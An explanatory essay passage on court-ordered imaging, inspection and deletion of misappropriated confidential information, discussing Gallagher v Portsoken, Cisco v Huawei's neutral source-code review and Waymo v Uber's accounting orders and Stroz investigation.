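- Without that assurance, a judge may still make the order if refusing it would risk sufficiently greater injustice than granting it.

She also applied the ordinary test for interim injunctions, from *American Cyanamid*, under which the court considers whether there is a serious question to try, whether damages would be adequate and where the balance of convenience lies.

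The admissions in the draft defence gave Slade the high degree of assurance she needed, and the emails showed that some of the defendants had known they were doing wrong. A trial judge would probably order destruction anyway. She considered the milder option of having the defendants find and delete the material themselves, but was not satisfied that she could trust them to do it. They might keep some of it, deliberately or by accident, and their emails revealed "a high degree of subterfuge". Their compliance with the July order did not change her mind.

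Slade never identified any misuse after July 2015, so she left Weekes's point about evidence largely unanswered. She inferred a continuing risk from the defendants' earlier conduct and from the gap between what they first admitted and what their documents later showed. This seems reasonable, but most of the evidence for it came from the defendants' own disclosure, so a cynical defendant might conclude that disclosing less would be safer.

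### How the expert was to delete the files

Slade described the procedure at the end of her judgment:

1. The defendants deliver their devices and computers to an outside computer expert, who makes any images that do not already exist and keeps a copy.
2. The expert runs search terms over the material. Gallagher had drafted terms to catch its own name and those of its business units, and also documents that the defendants had probably derived from its information.
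3. The expert lists whatever seems to fall within the order and shows the list to the defendants.
4. If the defendants agree about an item, the expert deletes it irretrievably from their devices. It survives on the image.
5. If they disagree, the expert still removes any item that he or she considers within the order. The defendants cannot use it before the trial, but may ask the court or an agreed arbitrator to decide whether it contains or uses Gallagher's information.

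Deletion before trial was defensible because the expert kept a copy. Slade allowed destruction only on condition that the expert preserved everything. If an expert deleted the only copy of a disputed price list, Gallagher would lose evidence of what the defendants had, and the defendants would lose any chance of proving that the list was theirs. An image made beforehand prevents both losses and lets the defendants get a file back if the judge at trial finds that it was theirs.

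The drawback is that the information still exists, and Gallagher has to rely on the expert to keep the image sealed until somebody destroys it. The judgment does not settle what happens to the image after the trial. Press accounts differ on who was to hold it. The trade magazine Insurance Times reported that the court would keep a second copy, but Slade assigned that task to the expert.

Disputed items were harder, because the two brokers competed on price. Portsoken did not want Gallagher to see its rates, but Gallagher would struggle to contest a document it knew nothing about. During the hearing, Gallagher agreed not to see disputed items that the defendants said contained their own confidential information, and suggested that a summary might be enough. Slade's order also let Portsoken keep documents that were already public or part of its day-to-day trading. Weekes proposed telling Gallagher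 nothing about these excluded documents. Nicholls objected that Portsoken could then keep confidential files and no one could challenge it. Insurance Times reported that in March 2016 Slade ruled that Gallagher must receive a brief summary of each excluded document.

A summary is probably enough to identify a client list. It would help much less with a table of premiums that someone at Portsoken had worked out using Gallagher's, because the evidence of copying would be in the figures. Whoever decides the dispute would have to compare the two tables directly.

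By March the lawyers had narrowed the search terms and agreed on most of them, and Slade decided the rest. She refused Gallagher a speedy trial because the defendants had so much work to do to comply with the order, and set the trial for October. The parties settled. According to Insurance Times' *Agreement ends long-running Gallagher and Portsoken legal battle*, the terms were confidential except that a court order "secures Gallagher's confidential information" and protects the client base of the two business units. Neither side announced what the expert had found or deleted.

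### Whose expert it was

Accounts of the case disagree about who did this work. In Insurance Age's *Gallagher wins injunction to protect confidential information*, the defendants appoint an "independent IT expert at their own cost". In the law firm Kingsley Napley's *Thinking of taking your employer's confidential information to a competitor?* (2016), Portsoken's IT consultants do it. The law firm Bristows' *High Court allows search and destruction of confidential information on ex-employees' electronic devices* (2016) first implies that Gallagher itself could inspect the devices and destroy files, then mentions an expert appointed by the defendant.

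In Slade's words, the devices were to go to "an external computer expert appointed by the defendants". The expert came from outside Portsoken but was a party expert, not a neutral examiner. Some of the confusion about this may come from Gallagher's change of position. Its own expert had carried out the inspection under the July order, and it accepted a defence expert only during the February hearing.

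This is an odd result for a judge who had just declined to trust the defendants with the deletion. In *A "nudge and a wink"* (2016), a post on the intellectual property blog The IPKat, Annsley Merelle Ward found it curious that the parties had not jointly appointed an independent expert. She acknowledged that experts in English litigation owe a duty to the court whoever hires them, but she worried more about the expert's first pass. If the expert wrongly decides that a document falls outside the order, it never goes on the list, nobody disputes it, and it returns to the defendants with their laptops. She suggested that the two sides agree on a joint briefing for the expert, and that Gallagher nominate its own independent expert to help check the first pass under a duty of confidence.

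Slade's March ruling on summaries does not obviously fix this, since it concerned documents that the expert had found and the defendants wanted to exclude. A second expert could partly remedy it by searching the retained image again with better terms. But the judgment does not require anyone to do that, or to search the cleaned devices after the deletion.

### Warm Zones and Cox: looking without deleting

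Slade's nearest precedent was *Warm Zones v. Thurley* (2014), in which Mrs Justice Simler ordered the imaging and inspection of two former employees' computers but no deletion. Warm Zones was a non-profit company that advised households on energy and kept a database about them. Documents from tribunal proceedings suggested that the two had details from the database and, while still employed, had passed them to another company or were prepared to. According to BDBF's *Court order allows imaging and inspection of ex-employees' computers*, they replied that they had been "talking up" the data they held. Simler thought the database had commercial value and that damages would be inadequate. Warm Zones appointed the expert and paid for the searches, which BDBF thinks probably made the order easier to get.

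In *Cox v. Spencer* (2017), the High Court appointed an independent expert to examine a former employee's computer and hard drive. According to the law firm Orrick (2017), the expert was to look for the employer's confidential information and for signs that someone had deleted it, much as the Missouri court had asked in *Ameriwood*. The judge found that the defendant had not been fully open when first asked, and held that he had only himself to blame for the search. The two sides split the cost equally.

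In both cases the employer did not yet know what the former employees had. Thurley and her colleague might really have been exaggerating, and an order to delete would have made little sense until someone had checked what they had. Gallagher had admissions and thousands of documents by the time it asked for deletion, so Slade could be fairly sure there was something to delete. The Cox order came closest of the three to the neutral arrangement Ward wanted, but it required the expert only to investigate.

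### Whether later courts have followed the order

Kingsley Napley expected requests for destruction to become more common after Gallagher. In later cases, the courts have instead concentrated on preserving evidence and limiting who may look at it. The main case is the Court of Appeal's *TBD (Owen Holland) Limited v Simons* (2020), on searches ordered without warning the defendant. Linstead (2021), in *Accessing the Other Side's Computers?*, summarises the rules that Lord Justice Arnold laid down in that case. Unless the case is exceptional, the forensic expert keeps the images and nobody searches them until both sides have come to court. After that, the presumption is that the defendant discloses relevant documents in the normal way. A claimant may not search the images unilaterally, and the parties must agree the search terms or have the court set them.

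Linstead, a barrister, concludes that lawyers should now regard Gallagher "with considerable caution". He sees no good reason for destruction before the end of the trial, because an image existed and the information had been removed from the defendants' system. This criticism is a little hard to follow, because that removal was the destruction Slade ordered, and she kept the image. Her procedure also meets most of Arnold's conditions. She heard both sides first, Gallagher did not search the images, and she ruled on the disputed search terms. Arnold's decision makes it harder to justify early deletion as a way of protecting evidence, since imaging alone does that, so a claimant who wants early deletion has to show a risk that the defendant will use the files before trial.

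An earlier case in Linstead's account, *Hi-Level Enterprises v. Levine* (2018), comes closer to checking a deletion. The judge allowed the devices that the defendants had handed over to be searched, using specified terms, for any trace of the claimant's database and for evidence that the defendants had tried to delete it, as they said they had. He refused a second search, for signs that parts of the database had been transferred to devices they had not handed over, because the proposed wording gave the specialist too much freedom.

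More recent rulings treat imaging and deletion separately. In the High Court's *Darchem Engineering Limited v Andrew Richardson* (2025), an engineering company discovered that a former employee had emailed himself documents about its work on warships. When it contacted him, he went through his personal account and, in his words, "deleted everything I could immediately find". The judge treated this as evidence that he might delete more, and ordered imaging promptly because recoverable emails could become unrecoverable. Richardson undertook to hand over what he still had, but the judge did not order an expert to delete anything. *Imaging orders in UK employment disputes* (Crisp and Twitchett, 2026) describes *Vertical Aerospace v. Ngoma*, in which an aircraft company got an image of a departing engineer's devices and accounts, but the court then refused to let it inspect the contents.

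Crisp and Twitchett still list deletion among the remedies an employer should consider, but neither they nor Linstead mentions a later employee case in which a court repeated Slade's order. Early deletion orders exist elsewhere. The law firm Wiggin reports that Mr Justice Saini granted the company Ince a mandatory injunction for the delivery up, deletion or destruction of its information. The defendant had not been identified, so Ince had no known device on which to check whether the information had been deleted.

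## Cisco v. Huawei: a neutral expert checks that copied code is gone

The orders in *Gallagher* and *Covetrus* dealt with documents that a defendant could delete and do without. Source code inside a product is harder to remove. Deleting part of a router's operating system may stop the router from working, so the defendant has to write a replacement, and an examiner has to judge whether it is really new. In 2003, three years before the *Ameriwood* order, the network equipment makers Cisco and Huawei agreed to have a neutral expert make that judgment.

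### From the lawsuit to the dismissal

Cisco sued Huawei and two of its American subsidiaries in a federal court in Texas on 23 January 2003. *Cisco Files Patent Suit Against Huawei* (Singer, 2003) reports that the complaint was about Huawei's Quidway products. Cisco alleged that Huawei had copied its manuals and the source code of IOS, the operating system of Cisco's routers, and had infringed its patents.

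Huawei soon admitted part of this, acknowledging that its own router software, the Versatile Routing Platform (VRP), contained code from Cisco's module for EIGRP, a proprietary protocol that routers use to share information about available routes. According to declarations by Huawei's staff, summarised in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Huawei Technologies, Co., Ltd* (Ward, 2003), someone from outside the company gave an employee a disk of router code in June 1999, and a month later the EIGRP code on it reached the engineer writing Huawei's version. Cisco disputed this account.

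Judge Ward granted a preliminary injunction on 6 June 2003. It barred Huawei from using or selling, anywhere in the world, an operating system that contained Cisco's EIGRP module or was derived from it. Huawei also could not let engineers who had read or worked with that code write comparable functions for future versions of VRP. This second restriction addressed the risk that engineers would reproduce the code from memory, which no disk search can detect. Cisco had asked for an order covering all its source code, but Ward found that it had not justified one beyond EIGRP.

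Huawei had a commercial reason to want its rewritten products cleared, because the American company 3Com planned to sell them through a joint venture. CRN's *New 3Com Enterprise Switch Could Raise Issues In Cisco-Huawei Suit* reported that both companies asked the court to declare that the new products did not infringe. Instead, on 1 October 2003, Cisco and Huawei announced a deal. They asked the court to suspend the case for six months and, according to *Cisco Halts Huawei Suit* (Haley, 2003), agreed to appoint an independent expert to verify Huawei's compliance. Huawei would stop selling the disputed products and submit the modified ones for review.

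The expert's final report on the source code is dated 15 June 2004, and Cisco dropped the suit that July. By then Huawei had changed its command line interface (the typed commands that control a router), its manuals and help screens, and parts of its source code. Internet News' *Cisco Withdraws Suit Against Huawei* reports that Cisco said an independent expert had verified compliance. Cisco told reporters that the review was complete but declined to give details, according to ITWeb.

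### How an expert compares source code

An expert who has both companies' source code can start by looking for matching lines and passages, since hashes of whole files are little help once someone has pasted a routine into a larger program. The expert then has to identify and set aside matches that exist only because both companies used the same open-source library or code-generating tool.

The most revealing matches are often in parts of the code that don't affect how the program runs. Programmers write comments as notes to one another, and the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, ignores them. In C, it also ignores most spacing. Two programmers who solve the same problem separately may write similar instructions, but they have no technical reason to write identical comments with identical spacing. At a criminal trial of Huawei in Brooklyn in November 2026, a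 prosecutor showed jurors Cisco's and Huawei's router code side by side. She said the two matched exactly, even in an engineer's stray comment about someone named "Bob" (Li, 2026, *Tech company Huawei built its business on repeated crimes, prosecutors tell jurors*).

Shared errors can also suggest copying, because competent engineers often arrive at the same correct answer but are much less likely to make the same mistake in the same place. Cisco alleged in 2003 that Huawei's operating system shared text strings, file names and bugs with IOS, according to Converge Digest.

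Someone who copies code can rename every variable and delete every comment in an afternoon, so the expert also compares structure: the order of operations, how the program divides its work into routines, and which routine calls which. Software can help by reducing each program to a sequence of symbols or a tree. A long structural match suggests that someone worked from the original, even if little of its wording survives. A match in a short routine is weaker evidence because there may be only a few sensible ways to arrange it.

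Programmers also make functional choices, where the code could have behaved differently and still done its job. For example, the C routine `strcmp` compares two pieces of text and reports which comes first. Given "cat" and "car", which differ in the third letter, one version might return 2, the difference between the numeric codes for "t" and "r", while another might return 1. Both are correct, because the C standard requires only a positive number. One shared choice of this kind proves very little, but a series of them is harder to explain as coincidence.

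A match can also have an innocent explanation other than chance. Cisco discovered that Huawei's routers identified themselves to a network as Cisco products. It argued that this must come from copied code unless Huawei had deliberately programmed it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Cisco expands Huawei charges*. What seems to be the same evidence did not persuade Ward. The identification numbers were public, and as far as he could tell, Huawei had used Cisco's number to make its routers compatible. A programmer might reproduce a rival's bug for the same reason.

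A copyright claim requires more than proof of copying. Under the test Ward applied, a court first filters out whatever copyright does not protect, such as ideas, processes and public domain material, and then compares what remains. He refused to restrict Huawei's command line interface at that stage because Cisco had not done this analysis.

### What the expert found

In 2012, eight years after the dismissal, Cisco published five excerpts from the expert's report on its blog. Most concern `strcmp`, a routine that compares strings of text. A reader commented that every C library has such a routine, which made it an incredibly odd thing to steal. That is a fair point about its commercial value, but it hardly weakens the evidence of copying, because Huawei's programmers could have used another routine. According to the expert, they already had three of their own.

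Huawei's developers had many options, so the expert took a shared functional choice as a sign that they had seen Cisco's code, even where the two routines differed in their details. The expert was much firmer about the comments and spacing, whose "exactness" indicated that someone had electronically copied Cisco's code and inserted it into Huawei's. This difference in confidence seems justified, because an engineer who had once read Cisco's routine might make the same functional choices from memory but would be very unlikely to remember the spacing. The expert called the nearly identical routines "beyond coincidence" and traced Huawei's version to a specific Cisco file.

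The expert also wrote that Huawei had "misappropriated this code", but a comparison of two texts cannot fully support that claim. Under the Texas law that Ward applied, a trade secret claim requires proof that the defendant acquired the secret by improper means. Ward had called this the difficult question and left it open. Matching comments show that the text came from Cisco's file, but not whether Huawei's employee stole it, bought it or received it on a disk from a stranger.

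The U.S. Department of Justice later published a second selection of findings in its *Superseding Indictment* (2020), which refers to Cisco only as "Company 1" and quotes a neutral expert chosen jointly by the parties. According to the indictment, the expert found two Huawei routines substantially similar to Cisco's code or derived from it. The expert also agreed with Cisco that portions of four others "were copied", and found that one routine "was copied in its entirety and modified slightly". Cisco's excerpts refer instead to two compromised library files. These figures are hard to reconcile because a file can hold several routines and the indictment does not identify the report it quotes. The confidentiality agreement covered even the number of reports.

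### Whether the modified products were clean

The expert had to decide whether Huawei had copied code and whether its modified products were now free of it. The excerpts show that the expert found copying. On 15 June 2004, the expert concluded that the modified products were not free of the copied code. Huawei had replaced the library code in a later version of VRP, but the expert wrote that "the replacement methodology was flawed and must be redone", adding that a proper procedure would be simple.

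None of the excerpts explains the flaw. Huawei's engineers may have edited the copied routines when they should have started afresh. A common way to avoid this is a *clean room*, in which one team describes what the code must do and a second team, which has never seen the original, writes new code from that description. The expert can then check the records of who saw what as well as the finished code. The records matter because a skilled rewrite of copied code may leave no matching text, so finding no match is weaker evidence that code was written independently than a matching comment is that it was copied.

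Cisco dropped the case within weeks of this report and said that the expert had verified compliance. Presumably Huawei redid the replacement and the expert checked it again, since Cisco had little reason to accept code that the expert had just rejected. But no public document describes that second check, so Cisco's statement is the only public evidence that the modified software passed.

According to Cisco, none of the copied code in the excerpts belonged to EIGRP, the part that Huawei had admitted using and said it had removed. It came from core parts of the routing software, where Ward had refused an injunction for lack of proof. Huawei's account of what needed replacing was therefore incomplete, whether or not its managers knew that, and a neutral expert who checked only EIGRP would have missed the other copying.

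### Two accounts of a confidential report

Until 2012, the public knew little about the review beyond what Cisco had announced when it dropped the suit. That year Charles Ding, Huawei's chief representative in the United States, said, as quoted by Cisco, that Huawei had provided its source code for review, that "there was not any infringement found", and that Cisco had withdrawn the case. He also said the disputed code had come from a third-party partner and was already openly available on the internet.

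Mark Chandler, Cisco's general counsel, replied that Cisco would waive confidentiality and suggested that Huawei publish the expert's complete final report. When Huawei did not respond, he published excerpts, relying on a clause that let either side answer improper statements by the other. Computerworld reported that Huawei said its lawyers were reviewing his post.

If the excerpts are accurate, Ding was wrong to say the review found no infringement. They do not disprove his story about the third party, which concerns how Huawei got the code. But that story had changed somewhat since 2003, when the declarations in Ward's opinion described a disk and did not mention the internet. The 2020 indictment alleges that the original third-party explanation was false.

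Cisco is partly responsible for the confusion. In July 2004 it announced that an expert had verified Huawei's compliance, but didn't mention that the expert had found copied code and rejected the first replacement. Anyone who had read only that announcement would have found Ding's account fairly plausible. Cisco's lawyers had advised that it could justify releasing the full report, but Chandler released only five short passages.

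Cisco and the prosecutors chose all the public excerpts, and both were accusing Huawei. A reader cannot tell how many routines the expert compared, or how often the expert rejected Cisco's allegations. The indictment's wording, that the expert "agreed with" Cisco about four routines, suggests that Cisco had put forward a list, and the expert may have sided with Huawei on other routines. The two companies could have prevented much of this argument by agreeing in 2003 to publish a one-page result. Without revealing any of either company's code, it could have stated which versions the expert had examined, whether they contained copied code, and whether Huawei had since replaced it.

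The 2026 trial brought the comparison into open court but did not resolve the dispute about the expert. Huawei's lawyer, Brian Heberlig, acknowledged to jurors that lines of Cisco's code had turned up in Huawei's software more than two decades earlier. He said Huawei had recalled routers sold in the United States in response and offered customers Cisco routers instead. The jury convicted Huawei of conspiring to steal trade secrets, among other charges, and acquitted it of racketeering conspiracy and conspiracy to obstruct justice (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*). Several companies besides Cisco were alleged victims, and the report does not tie any conviction to Cisco's code. Huawei plans to appeal.

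### What the review could confirm

If Cisco's 2004 statement is accurate, the expert confirmed that the versions of certain Huawei products submitted that year no longer contained the Cisco code the expert had looked for. That was useful to Cisco, which worried mainly about a cheaper router running Cisco's software. But any new release of VRP could reintroduce the code, and the settlement announcements mention no later inspections.

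Even for the versions reviewed, the result depended on what each company supplied. The expert could recognise only copying from the source code Cisco had handed over. Huawei supplied the source code to be checked, but customers receive compiled software, which lacks the comments and spacing that were so revealing in `strcmp`. An expert can check that the two correspond by compiling the supplied code and comparing the result with the software on a router taken from a shop. The published excerpts don't show whether this expert did so.

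It is also unclear how much of the code the expert read. Chandler described a review of the rest of Huawei's code beyond EIGRP, while prosecutors called it a "limited examination of small portions" in the indictment. If the prosecutors are right, the expert's findings of copying stand, but the unread portions could have contained more copied code.

Older routers were another gap. The indictment alleges that Huawei erased the memory of the recalled routers and shipped them to China before Cisco could get to them, and that its subsidiary Futurewei tried to connect remotely to routers already sold and erase the code there. If so, Huawei was destroying evidence as it removed Cisco's code, much as Ameriwood's former employees did with Window Washer. The press report of the obstruction acquittal does not connect that verdict to these routers.

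The expert's review of Huawei's products could not have established that the company no longer had Cisco's code, and nobody asked the expert to establish that. (A later software review at Uber also focused on the product.) Software companies normally keep old versions so they can maintain equipment already in use, so Huawei's archive probably still held the VRP releases that contained EIGRP. Engineers' computers and backups could have held more.

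At least one other copy existed in 2003. Ward quoted a declaration in which a Huawei witness described a second computer, used by the employee who had ultimately received the outside source code. It was in a safe in China because it held Huawei's own source code as well. Ward's injunction did not order Huawei to surrender or wipe the computer, and wiping it then would have destroyed evidence. Neither Cisco's excerpts nor the settlement announcements cover what happened to it afterwards.

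## Waymo v. Uber: an order to account for files and a review after settlement

In May 2017 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ordered Uber to say, more or less, where every copy of Waymo's files had gone. The terms that Cisco and Huawei announced had included no such requirement. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, accused Uber of benefiting from thousands of confidential files that an engineer, Anthony Levandowski, had taken when he left. The companies argued about the files until they settled in early 2018, without establishing where all of them were. An expert who reviewed Uber's software after the settlement made findings against Uber.

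### What Waymo could trace

Alsup set out Waymo's unusually good evidence of the copying in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiff's Motion* (2017). On December 3, 2015, Levandowski searched Waymo's intranet for instructions on logging in to a password-protected store of design files. Eight days later he installed the software it required and downloaded more than 14,000 files (9.7 gigabytes) to his work laptop. About 2 gigabytes came from folders on LiDAR, the laser sensors that help a self-driving car detect its surroundings. On December 14 he attached a portable storage device to the laptop for about eight hours, and on December 18 he reformatted the laptop, wiping it. In January he exported six more documents to a personal device and then resigned without notice.

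A Google security engineer did not discover the downloads until about October 2016. By then Uber had bought Levandowski's new company, Otto, for about $680 million and put him in charge of its self-driving cars. That December, a supplier's email about Otto and Uber reached a Waymo employee by mistake. It included drawings of a circuit board that Waymo thought closely resembled its own. Waymo sued in February 2017.

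Waymo's records traced the files only as far as the portable device. Levandowski answered almost no questions, relying on his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself. Uber did not deny that he had taken the files, but said it had searched its servers with various terms and found none of the files. According to Fortune's *Uber Says It Never Told Levandowski to Take Waymo's Files* (2017), Uber also denied telling him to download anything.

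Alsup gave the server searches little weight. The two sides disagreed about whether the searches were adequate, and even if they were, Levandowski could have kept the files on his own devices and consulted them whenever he liked. Uber could then present a sudden advance as independent work or as the product of Levandowski's brilliance. Alsup thought such misuse "might be virtually untraceable".

### Why the judge did not halt Uber's programme

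Waymo asked Alsup to bar Uber from using its 121 listed trade secrets until the trial, but he thought Waymo had claimed too much. It had usually settled on one solution to an engineering problem but claimed a whole family of solutions as its secret. He called one claim, about the spacing of lasers behind a lens, "nothing more than Optics 101". An injunction covering all 121 would effectively have stopped Uber's self-driving work to protect a partly invalid list.

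Two narrower claims were much stronger. Uber's current LiDAR, called Fuji, matched Waymo's design in specific details of how laser diodes sit on circuit boards and how the boards and diodes are arranged. Uber had no credible explanation of how it had arrived at its placement of the diodes on the boards. An Uber engineer testified that this choice had mattered little even in Waymo's design and "was easy to type", but Alsup did not believe this testimony. Uber called the arrangement of boards and diodes obvious but could not point to any publication or other LiDAR that used it.

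The judge still declined to bar Uber from using either feature before trial, because the hardship to Uber would have been out of proportion to what Waymo had shown so far. He also counted Waymo's shifting definitions against it. The main restriction required Uber to remove Levandowski from all LiDAR work. Uber had recently done so itself, so the order added little burden.

This was a defensible compromise, but it allowed Uber to keep building on a design that might already contain Waymo's information. Alsup expected that separating out that information after a trial would be "a bone-crushing endeavor". He warned that a jury verdict for Waymo could still lead to an injunction to remove Waymo's secrets from Uber's technology.

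### What Uber had to account for

A March order had already required Uber to produce the files and explain any deletions. On May 11, Alsup added much more:

- *Return.* By noon on May 31, Uber had to use its full authority as an employer and contracting party to get the files, and every copy, excerpt and summary, back to Waymo or the court.
- *Accounting.* By June 23, it had to state under oath who had seen or heard any part of the material, what they had learned, when and for what purpose. It also had to trace the custody of every copy.
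- *Communications log.* By the same date, it had to list every conversation or message in which Levandowski had mentioned LiDAR to its staff, suppliers or consultants.
- *Inspection.* Waymo's lawyers and one expert could inspect all of Uber's ongoing LiDAR work, including source code, schematics and emails.
- *Monitoring.* A special master would verify compliance under a protocol approved by the court, visiting Uber's premises and monitoring communications where necessary.

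The order applied to everything Levandowski had downloaded and kept, whether or not it was a trade secret. Alsup could therefore doubt most of Waymo's 121 trade secret claims and still require that all the files be returned.

The accounting also covered information that people could remember and use without the files, so Alsup told Uber to "do more than query servers with term searches" and to interview people who had discussed LiDAR with Levandowski. But this part of the order relied on Uber to investigate itself, and Levandowski, the most important witness, was refusing to answer questions.

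The special master's job was to check Uber's compliance and, above all, to make sure that Levandowski stayed away from LiDAR. The special master was not a forensic examiner instructed to find and delete files. The special master also handled evidence disputes, and concluded that Uber should have given Waymo a former employee's letter containing allegations about Uber's conduct.

### The investigation before the purchase

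Uber already had a report that contained some of the answers. In March 2016, lawyers for Uber and Otto had hired Stroz Friedberg, the forensic firm that later worked on the *Covetrus* case, to investigate five Otto employees. Its *Summary Report Project Unicorn Investigation* (2016), dated August 5, was meant to help the lawyers judge whether the five had kept Google's information or broken their duties to Google.

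Stroz called its investigation independent, but the two companies' lawyers supervised it, so Stroz was a party expert. Uber says it commissioned the work to keep Google's intellectual property out (BuzzFeed News, *Uber's Internal Investigation Into Allegedly Stolen Trade Secrets Was Just Made Public*). It still fought to withhold the report from Waymo. In June 2017, Alsup upheld a magistrate judge's ruling that Uber had to produce it (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motions for Relief from Judge Corley's Nondispositive Pretrial Order*, 2017). Levandowski's appeal delayed production until September.

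The investigators collected 53 devices and online accounts and processed more than 1.5 million files. They checked the USB devices the employees had handed over against the serial numbers recorded on the employees' computers. They found about 50,000 Google work emails on Levandowski's MacBook, though he had initially said he did not synchronise his Google mail with it. Between September 2015 and March 2016, he had also opened about 347 files that he identified as Google's. Stroz found it "difficult to believe" that he had not known how much he had.

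Stroz reviewed source code much less thoroughly. It identified about 176,800 source code files, nearly all of them on the devices of another employee, Soren Juelsgaard, but did not review them further because it could not tell which related to Google. The investigators probably lacked a reference set of Google code, because a firm working confidentially for Google's competitor could hardly have asked Google for one.

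Google's records might also have changed how Stroz interpreted something else it found. Logs on Levandowski's personal MacBook showed about 24,000 files in a folder called "chauffeur-svn", and then in the trash, on December 14, 2015. Chauffeur was Google's name for the self-driving project, and SVN was the store from which Levandowski had downloaded files three days earlier. He had also attached the portable device to his work laptop on December 14. Stroz thought the deletion could have been an honest attempt to get rid of Google's material before he left the company. Google's logs and the MacBook's logs together make it look at least as likely that the downloaded files had passed through the MacBook. But the number of files differs, and neither set of logs proves that they did.

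### Five disks and a shredding company

Levandowski told Stroz that while searching his home for devices, he had found five disks in a storage unit in a closet. They held Google source code, design files and laser files. He said he told Uber about them at a meeting that Uber's lawyers dated to March 11, 2016. By his account, Uber executive Cameron Poetzscher told him to preserve the disks, while Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, wanted nothing to do with them and told him to "do what he needed to do". Uber later gave Waymo a shorter account, in which Kalanick told Levandowski not to bring any Google information into Uber.

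Levandowski said he then took the disks to a shredding company in Oakland, watched the staff destroy them, paid cash and got no receipt. Stroz visited the company, Shred Works, twice that April. Nobody recognised his photograph. The company said it issued a receipt for every job, but a manager found none that he had signed. She found one dated March 14 for five disks, paid in cash, with an illegible signature. It might have been his, but Stroz could not connect it to him.

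Even a firm match would have shown only that someone shredded five disks, not what was on them or whether Levandowski had already copied them. He said he had last opened the Google material on them by January 2015, well before the big download. But Stroz found signs that the storage unit had backed up his MacBook, and the two had last been connected on March 8, 2016. If the backups were still running in December 2015, the disks could have held the "chauffeur-svn" folder too. An examiner could have checked this from an image of the disks. By March, as Stroz pointed out, Levandowski knew that it would preserve and possibly remediate such material, and he should have left the material to that process.

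### What compliance produced

On the eve of trial, Alsup reviewed Uber's conduct in the *Omnibus Order on Extent to Which Accusations re Uber's Litigation Misconduct* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2018). He concluded that Uber had mostly complied with the orders to produce and return the files. He was also irritated with Waymo, which he thought had "whined" throughout, making the serious complaints hard to pick out.

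Uber did not disclose the disks until June 8, 2017, although three of its executives had known about them since March 2016. It blamed confusion over legal privilege, an excuse Alsup called "suspiciously convenient". He found that Uber had violated the March order and planned to tell the jury so. The communications log was incomplete when it arrived on June 23. Waymo told the court that Uber had substantially updated it three times by July 3, and the additions continued until September 5. Alsup thought a rushed schedule might be the only reason, and left the jury to decide.

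The best places to look for the files were two personal laptops that Levandowski had used for Uber work. Uber demanded them in April 2017 and he refused, which Uber later cited as a reason for firing him. His own lawyers, whose client might face prosecution, then ran some searches and sent Uber the results, which included none of the downloaded files. They didn't tell Uber how they had searched. Nobody could confidently identify the machines, and Alsup would not let Uber rely on the results at trial unless it proved that these were the laptops Levandowski had used at work.

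Some downloaded files did turn up outside Uber. According to Waymo, they were in the exhibits to Stroz's report and in a database it had built from Levandowski's devices. In April 2017, after Waymo had sued, Stroz sent a copy of the database to Levandowski's personal lawyer. One of Uber's own law firms, Morrison & Foerster, held other material it had received while representing Levandowski in separate proceedings. Stroz also held roughly a hundred of Levandowski's hard drives, some of which it had never imaged. Waymo argued that this undermined Uber's claim to have locked his devices in a "vault".

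Uber could not just tell Stroz to return everything, because Stroz had promised Levandowski's lawyer before the investigation began that it would restrict what it passed on to the companies' lawyers. On June 12, 2017, twelve days after the deadline for returning the files, Uber wrote to Stroz that it should give the material to Waymo and not keep or destroy it. Uber conceded in the same letter that it seemed to lack the contractual power to insist, and Alsup later accepted this. His *Order to Show Cause* in the US District Court for the Northern District of California required Stroz and Morrison & Foerster to explain what entitled anyone to "knowingly receive and keep suspected stolen property" after a demand for its return.

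An investigation that was supposed to keep Google's files away from Uber had therefore produced more copies that Uber could not get back. An agreement with an examiner should specify from the start who can order the return of the images, and it should not give that power to the person under investigation.

By January 2018, nobody had reported finding the 14,000 files on Uber's own servers. Uber said that Waymo's searches of other devices and servers had found no misappropriated trade secrets, and that it had let Waymo inspect its facilities and LiDAR designs eleven times. This is real evidence in Uber's favour, but the searches were less complete than they may sound. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2017), Uber located 15,000 of Levandowski's Otto emails and about 85 gigabytes of his Otto documents in late September 2017, none of which it had previously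 produced. People involved in the Otto deal had also deleted hundreds of text messages, and Uber staff had used messaging services that erase conversations automatically.

Alsup intended to let Waymo argue that these lost messages might explain why it had found so little. He postponed deciding whether Uber had destroyed evidence on purpose until after Waymo presented its case at trial, but the parties settled first.

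### A review of what the software did

The companies settled in February 2018, several days into the trial. Uber agreed to pay around $245 million, according to Engadget (2019), and the two sides jointly hired an independent software expert, a neutral whose task was very different from Stroz's in 2016. Uber's quarterly report of November 2019, as quoted in Silicon UK's *Uber Still Using Waymo Technology*, describes the expert's purpose as ensuring that Uber's self-driving hardware and software "do not misappropriate Waymo intellectual property".

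Dara Khosrowshahi, who had replaced Kalanick as chief executive, said at the time of the settlement that he did not believe any of Waymo's trade secrets had reached Uber. After prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts of stealing trade secrets in August 2019, Khosrowshahi said that "it sure looked like" Levandowski had taken information from Google, according to Newcomer and Chang (2019), in *Uber CEO Says It 'Sure Looked Like' Levandowski Took Google's Files*. The two statements are consistent, since Levandowski could have taken the files without copying them to Uber's systems. He was sentenced to 18 months in prison in August 2020, as Fortune reported, and President Trump pardoned him the following January.

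Uber disclosed interim findings from the expert in April 2019, shortly before it went public. In November it told investors that the expert had made final "adverse findings as to certain functions" in its self-driving software. It expected to have to pay a licence fee or make design changes that could take substantial time and money and delay its production of autonomous vehicles.

Waymo told Reuters that the findings "further confirm" its allegation that Uber had misappropriated its software intellectual property, according to a report carried by NDTV. Uber gave no details beyond its filing, which does not name the functions or describe the expert's test.

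An expert can recognise a function even without matching lines like those in Huawei's code. Suppose one company's software slows a car near a parked van only when three conditions hold, and checks them in an unusual order against particular thresholds. An engineer who remembers the method could rewrite it in another programming language. A search for the original file would find nothing, and a text comparison might miss the similarity too. An expert who traced each program's logic could still see the resemblance, but would then have to ask whether a competent team might have arrived at the same method independently.

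By May 2017, Alsup had already seen that Uber's Fuji lidar shared two of Waymo's design choices, even though searches of Uber's servers had found none of the missing files. A company can also keep files that its products no longer use, as Huawei probably did with old software releases in its archive.

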